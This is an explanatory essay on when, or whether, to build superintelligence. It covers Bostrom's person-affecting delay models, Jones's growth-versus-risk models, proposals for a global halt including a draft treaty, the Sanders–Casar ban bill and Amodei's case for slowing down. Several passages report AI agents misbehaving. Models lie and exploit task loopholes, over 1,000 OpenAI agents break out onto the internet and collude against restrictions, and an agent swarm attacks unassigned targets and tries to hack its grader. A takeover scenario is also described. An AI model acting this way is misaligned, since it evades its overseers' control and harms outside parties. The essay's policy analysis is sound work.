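The argument depends on whose interests count. Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting view*, which judges a policy only by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whichever policy is chosen. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. The *impersonal view* counts the value of future lives, whoever lives them. Bostrom leaves that view for another paper, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

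### The break-even risk

The simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Let *P* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, *L*₀ the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the number they would have if the launch succeeded. Launching gives people (1 − *P*) × *L*₁ years on average, and never launching gives them *L*₀. The two are equal when

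*P*\* = 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

and launching gives more years whenever the risk is below *P*\*.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. For *L*₁ he supposes that rejuvenation would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate, about 0.07% a year, implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

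The quality of those years can matter as much as their number. If a year after the launch is worth *k* times as much as a year now, the condition becomes *P*\* = 1 − *L*₀/(*kL*₁).

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, took these figures to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that this would be "highly misleading". The calculation shows only that average life expectancy is higher if AI is launched now than if it is never launched, provided the risk is below 97%. It is therefore no argument against waiting ten years.

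The same commenter pointed out that an average does not show how deaths are distributed. In this model, a 97% chance that everybody dies has the same value as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to distinguish killing people by lottery from letting technology proceed, and that many people also care about unequal outcomes. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but the model does not include them, so anyone who relies on them accepts that expected years of life cannot settle the question alone.

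### How long to wait

A government that could stop superintelligence could presumably also allow it later, so Bostrom uses his second model to work out when to launch. In the model, people die at a constant annual rate *m*₀ before launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. He sets these rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400 to match the life expectancies above. Safety research cuts the risk from launching by a fixed proportion *g* each year. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a risk that starts at *p*₀ falls to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years.

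Waiting is worthwhile while it lowers the danger of the launch by more than it raises the chance of dying beforehand. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the balance comes at a risk of 18.6%. Starting from 20%, the world would get there in about eight months. Bostrom reports these optimal delays, among others:

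| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense when safety improves steadily over a period of years. Waiting is pointless if safety improves more slowly than that, and only a short wait is needed if it improves very quickly.

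The model's constant death rate is a serious weakness when the delays are short. A rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Both rates can be consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, because most deaths come in old age. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of delay about threefold. Using 0.8% in the formula, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 18.6%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the wait would be about 11 years instead of the paper's eight months. If it started at 5%, launching at once would still be better.

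If superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. This is an upper limit, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. A year of delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. People who judge a pause on person-affecting grounds disagree mostly about whether a year can lower the risk that much, which depends on how fast safety research advances.

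### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, the first of which is discounting. Some people care less about a benefit the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life three decades from now counts for about 40% as much as one today. Discounting makes centuries of extra life less valuable but leaves an early death almost as bad as before, so the optimal launch moves later. The shift can be large when the risk falls slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years. If the risk stays at 50%, discounting makes it never worth taking.

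A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, because waiting postpones it. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should not launch at a risk above about 34% while safety was improving by 10% a year. Waiting would give them a better chance of surviving to enjoy that life.

The third complication is that most people value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Few would stake their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Bostrom represents this with a utility function from economics in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x*^(1−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. He takes γ = 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. Doubling the remaining years then makes them 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should take the bet only if the chance of winning is at least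 60%.

The effects largely offset one another. These are the optimal delays when safety improves by 10% a year, with each row adding to the one above:

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
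| With diminishing returns to extra years | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Launching after these delays would still mean accepting a large risk. In the bottom row, a world that starts with a 20% risk launches at 18%, and one that starts at 80% launches at 21%. If safety improved by 50% a year, both would wait until the risk was about 4%. The assumed speed of safety research affects these results far more than the refinements about human preferences do.

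### Who gains from haste

People's interests also conflict in ways that an average over everyone alive hides. If superintelligence offered 20 extra years of life, an 80-year-old with eight years left would break even at a 71% risk of immediate death, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would break even at 25%. People who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and ill may not survive a long wait.

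*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom thinks their view shortens the optimal delay, because the people who would gain most from moving quickly tend to be badly off. Poor countries have younger populations, but he calculates that poor people still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter.

Bostrom considers an objection he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. If that were right, the old would have little to gain and the young would have much to lose, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that long life seems unappealing now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would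 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but the patients were weighing months, and there is no evidence from people who have lived for centuries.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

All these models assume that safety improves at a steady rate, but researchers may learn faster once they can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore divides the future into two phases. The first lasts until there is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a term he uses loosely for AI on the verge of superintelligence. The second is a deliberate pause between having the system and fully deploying it.

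He assumes a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In a typical scenario AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

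If the decision-maker could also bring AGI forward, it would often be best to do so, because researchers learn more about safety in a year when the system exists. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the optimal plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Another model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the initial risk, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk because it reassures people sooner.

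The advice depends on the assumed windfall, and Bostrom chose the figure of 70% a year as an illustration, not a measurement. Even with the windfall, a world that hurries to AGI from an initial risk of 50% and pauses for 1.3 years launches with a risk of about 26%. The plan also requires someone able to pause at the end. A leading company could pause for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. A company can easily speed up the first phase alone, but the pause may need its rivals' agreement, and a company that sped up without pausing would make matters worse.

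He recognises the gap between such models and policy. Nobody can simply set the date, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the same choice through income. In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* each year but carries a constant annual probability δ of killing everyone. Society runs the AI for *T* years, then switches it off and keeps the gains. It survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), and consumption *c* has by then grown by a factor of e^(*gT*). Jones looks for the *T* that maximises

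e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the value of living at that level of consumption. The best moment to stop comes when

*u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/δ.

Society should run the AI as long as the growth it offers per unit of risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans, that value is now about six. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1% a year, the growth per unit of risk is ten, so society should run it at first. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further consumption, and eventually they should stop.

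The timing depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists again measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, here applied to consumption.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. On Jones's inputs, the value of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and its present level is 1, so the value is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth tomorrow would therefore justify a risk of at most one in seven. Many economists think 2 is more accurate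 than 1.

Longer lives change this result because their value is not subject to the same ceiling. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a great deal from more years of life. Suppose that AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and left incomes unchanged, and that people discounted the future by 1% a year. The discounted value of a life would rise by a third, which would offset a one-off risk of up to 25%. Bostrom, summarizing earlier work, also notes that lower mortality greatly increases the tolerable risk in Jones's model. The case for a large gamble therefore depends much more on medical progress than on higher incomes. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life has little reason to accept a risk of more than a few per cent.

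In 2025 Jones considered the value of prevention in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. Jones also points out that the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of around 0.3%. In most of his simulations, the world should spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The two papers are compatible, because a risk can be worth taking if the alternative is to give up the technology, and still be far larger than it should be because people have spent too little on reducing it. The British rule that a tolerable risk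 must be as low as reasonably practicable likewise requires people to reduce a risk even when it is worth taking.

### If future generations count

The strongest objection to Bostrom's conclusion comes from his own earlier work. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies by about ten million years. Every second of delay forgoes trillions of potential lives, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of a billion. Bostrom says in the new paper that very long delays can "theoretically be impersonally optimal if they lower existential risk". The 2003 paper also said that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, since people now alive benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetimes. The two papers do not contradict each other, because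 Bostrom has changed which view he is exploring.

In practice humanity could not wait safely for ten million years, because it might destroy itself in some other way first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of deploying superintelligence against the other dangers it could prevent. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect the timing, and the main reason not to wait is the state risk from other dangers, *s* a year. If safety research again cuts the risk of a launch at the rate *r*, and a successful launch ends the state risk, it is best to launch once the launch risk falls to *s*/(*s* + *r*).

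If a world without superintelligence faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable risk from AI is a little under 1%. If the risk from AI began at 20%, the delay would be about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's person-affecting model. With a state risk of 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9% and the delay about eight years. The impersonal view therefore favours a much longer delay only if the world is fairly safe without superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more risk, so wider access to safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

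The person-affecting result changes if people care even modestly about future generations. One LessWrong commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's model to assume that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years, down from 1,120. Because the gains in the model are so large, giving up a small share of them allows a much longer delay.

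Surveys give no clear answer about how much people care about future generations. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most people who were given no further explanation did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80% of humanity. When asked to suppose that survivors would have an extremely good future, most did. People may well care about future generations but not usually think about them when judging a disaster.

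### The objections on LessWrong

Many of the LessWrong commenters accepted Bostrom's arithmetic but disputed his starting assumptions. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. He thought the surgery comparison lets a planner decide on the operation without consulting the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient does decide in the comparison, and that analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. He added that while concern for children favours delay, people's concern for their ageing parents favours haste. He conceded that he had not done the analysis that would include people's wish for the world to continue.

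Concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, as he says, but a wish for humanity to survive does not. Living people already have this wish, so even a person-affecting view should count it if that view respects what people want as well as how long and how well they live. Counting it would lengthen the delays, as the calculation with the 10% sacrifice shows.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more harshly, comparing the paper's stance to that of a person who wants to avoid death and does not care who else gets killed. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. He also complained that the paper states conclusions such as the surgery analogy without repeating that they hold only under one moral view. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not defend that view as correct or as his own view, all things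 considered, though it may form part of a more plausible position. He replied to Habryka that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

Habryka's first charge is unfair, because the model gives equal weight to the death of every living person and supports a launch only when it improves their average prospects. His complaint about presentation is better founded. The paper's moral view appears in the abstract and again before the first model, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison will miss that a launch could also prevent every future life.

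Other commenters questioned the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. His later models depend on it less, since discounting and diminishing returns reduce the value of distant centuries, but they still assume that everyone shares in the gains. If only a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the break-even risk in the simple model would still be 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. If the treatment reached only 3,000 billionaires, average life expectancy would rise by under five hours, and the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000. The distribution of the benefits therefore matters as much as their size, but Bostrom mostly treats it as outside the scope of his paper.

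He also treats death as the worst outcome. One commenter feared that people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The most practical objection is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom models this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that ordinary research would give people the same 1,400 years in time. Average life expectancy without superintelligence then rises from 40 to 380 years, and the break-even risk drops from 97% to 73%. Medical progress can have a larger effect on timing. Bostrom writes that if the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for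 superintelligence, since most people alive today could still expect to see it.

Some commenters suggested cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of later revival. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods already preserve enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles. He considers longevity medicine more promising for most people, though progress has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late. A pause that left such systems in use could therefore reduce its main harm, the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to benefit. He accepts that if people could become safe both individually and collectively without superintelligence, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

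## The argument for a worldwide halt

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that each year of research makes superintelligence somewhat safer to launch. People who want a worldwide halt doubt that researchers are on course to make it safe at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would cause human extinction, whoever built it.

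Advocates of a halt argue mainly that developers do not design an AI's behaviour directly. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but humans then invented sweeteners with no calories.

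Engineers usually overcome such ignorance by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to take over, because nobody could then undo a mistake. Researchers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could defeat them.

There is good evidence that developers cannot fully control even their current models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can easily get around a model's restrictions, and that models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. A more serious case came to light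 in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The problem of controlling AI may still be soluble, but the case for a halt requires only that nobody has solved it yet.

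Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Whether 10% is too much also depends on what people stand to gain, and in Bostrom's person-affecting models, launching is sometimes the better choice even at a higher risk.

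### A danger that people choose to create

Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence will be dangerous only if people build it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Governments know who these people and companies are and could tell them to stop, so on this view nearly all the risk is avoidable.

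The baseline risk each developer faces comes largely from the other developers' decisions. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen even without him, but his rivals can give the same reason and count Musk's company as part of what would happen anyway. Calling the whole danger a baseline treats all those decisions as if nobody were making them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, insists that humanity "can, very concretely, decide not to build our replacement".

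This argument does not resolve Amodei's objection that authoritarian countries would refuse to join. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, accepts that the United States and China would each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. He admits that attempts to stop great powers from developing a technology they badly want have a poor record, but he hopes they will come to see that superintelligence would take power away from them.

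### What to ban, and for how long

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Current proposals go much further but differ over what should stop and what would allow it to resume.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year, wants a treaty with no fixed end date. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes halting development of any general model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, has more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The last condition would now rule out any new general model close to the frontier. Regulators could still approve individual training runs if they were sure they were safe.

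Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls "tool AI". He would prevent superintelligence with hard caps on the computation used to train and run a model, because a system that runs fast enough can escape human supervision. For other powerful systems, he prefers licensing and strict legal liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not negligent.

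He also differs from most advocates of a halt in thinking that solving alignment would not be enough. People trying to control a superintelligence, he writes, would be like a fern trying to control General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. He says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

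Yudkowsky and Soares would set the strictest limit on hardware. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI methods, and they give no end date for the halt.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Large general models, and general models more capable than GPT-4 | When there is broad agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely |
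| Aguirre | Superintelligence, and general AI that is also highly autonomous and intelligent | When humanity understands such systems, can govern them and decides as a whole to build them |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that makes general AI more capable | When alignment research has a record of success over many years, among other conditions |

PauseAI also describes the condition for ending the pause as being able to build "provably safe" AI, which is much stricter than broad agreement that AI is safe. Experts might agree that a system was safe without anyone being able to prove it, so the pause could last decades longer under the stricter condition. How long a halt should last depends on how much risk the extra time would remove.

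### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed design for a halt, a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either of the two countries could veto its decisions. Each could also block any amendment, so neither could relax the treaty's terms alone.

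**Training limits.** The rules depend on how much computation a developer uses:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Developers need no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
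| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit slightly below the frontier because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, or place it under monitoring where it stood. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, whereas 100,000 of them could pass the upper limit in under three hours. Countries would therefore start with the largest data centres, on the day the treaty took effect. Under the proposal's timetable, they wouldn't be expected to register the smallest clusters until the second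 year. This conflicts with the 120-day deadline but matters less because those clusters are so slow.

Owners could keep their chips, but the coalition would monitor what the chips were doing through inspections, cameras and measurements of power use. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit how many chips companies made each year. An obvious weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Other members would then have to rely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

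The treaty would forbid research on more capable general AI and on better AI chips, including funding, publishing and teaching it. Its authors expect objections and write that they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but they think it necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without permission. Officials would also interview former AI researchers and track where they work.

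The closest precedent for restricting AI research is American law on nuclear weapons, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Applied research, such as drug discovery, would remain legal, but the boundary would be hard to police because a better way to train a specialised model may also work for a general one. PauseAI itself warns that a powerful enough narrow model might develop general abilities.

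**Countries outside the agreement.** Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that did not join, which would also give those countries a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The country under attack would have made no such promise, so enforcement could lead to war. The same measures could apply to members that cheated. A member could leave after a year's notice, but only if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters and the equipment to make more.

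Scher and colleagues recognise that no government is ready to sign this, so they describe one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems each year and warn each other before large training runs.
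3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The last stage shows that the authors want a long delay, possibly of decades, rather than a permanent ban. They attach no dates to the stages. They argue that more chips will spread with every year of waiting, making monitoring harder, so a gradual approach could leave the final agreement too weak to work.

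### What ordinary users would keep

People could still use chatbots that existed when the treaty took effect. Companies could run those models and make modest changes to them, and anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep it. Gamers and hobbyists would stay well below the limit on chips. Users would lose the next generation of general models, along with whatever those models might have done for medicine and science.

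This was a fairly simple promise in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement looks out of date. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. If a treaty froze training but let such models do AI research, they might find the better methods that the treaty forbids people to look for. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that governments would then need more invasive controls on how people use AI as well as how they train it. A treaty signed today would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models, although ordinary conversation and office work could continue.

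### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar say they are holding OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to their statements that they would stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

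*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, describes a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

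When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, the definition had changed to cover AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The change matters because some people would say today's models already match humans across a broad range of tasks.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out a more serious problem of definition. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is another of the six traits.

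Reason is a libertarian magazine and objects to the bill on other grounds too, but this criticism looks right. If current AI is as the sponsors describe it, the bill would make it a crime to keep running the leading models, even though the draft treaty would allow people to keep using them. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the precursor rule to new systems, or by specifying how much AI research a model must be able to automate before the rule applies.

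The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes the bill's permanent, unilateral ban. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them, so it is not a global pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

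Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. It has not become law, and in September Fortune wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill", aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support.

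### Support on condition that everyone stops

Some people would choose a global pause if they could but hesitate to campaign for one because they fear getting only a partial one. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave an influential early statement of this view in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and in much the same way as before. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

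Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would pause general improvements in AI, production of the most useful chips and major advances in algorithms. They would allow a further step once it was clear that it carried negligible catastrophic risk, and then pause again. He thought this could take decades.

He was much less sure about partial pauses. Researchers might move to countries without a pause, or companies might keep improving chips and algorithms during a ban on large training runs and then advance rapidly when it ended. Rules that relied on companies' honesty might drive out the cautious developers and leave the reckless ones. PauseAI shares some of this worry and accepts that a badly enforced or purely national pause could be worse than none.

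Karnofsky was open to some partial pauses. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no sign of an international agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. In the meantime he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to pause if their models become dangerous before adequate protections are ready, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could support them.

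He joined Anthropic in 2025. Since then, leaders of the largest companies have taken similar positions. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries also did so, weeks after he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. The two statements are compatible, because he can want an agreement and still expect it to fail.

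Because their support is conditional, these leaders don't have to give anything up until someone offers an agreement. Amodei's position in December 2026 was that American companies should not pause unless China does. He fears that an American moratorium would let China take the lead. Karnofsky was less cautious about acting first in 2023, when he hoped that such a moratorium would encourage other countries to take the danger seriously.

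## The argument for slowing down without stopping

Leaders who would pause only if everybody did must still decide how fast to build AI in the meantime. Since September 2026, Amodei has argued that they should slow down. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so it isn't fixed. But he also opposes a halt, because he thinks companies can build AI safely if they improve its capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

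### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He fears that this process, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He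 says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show researchers what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before AI reached critical capabilities.

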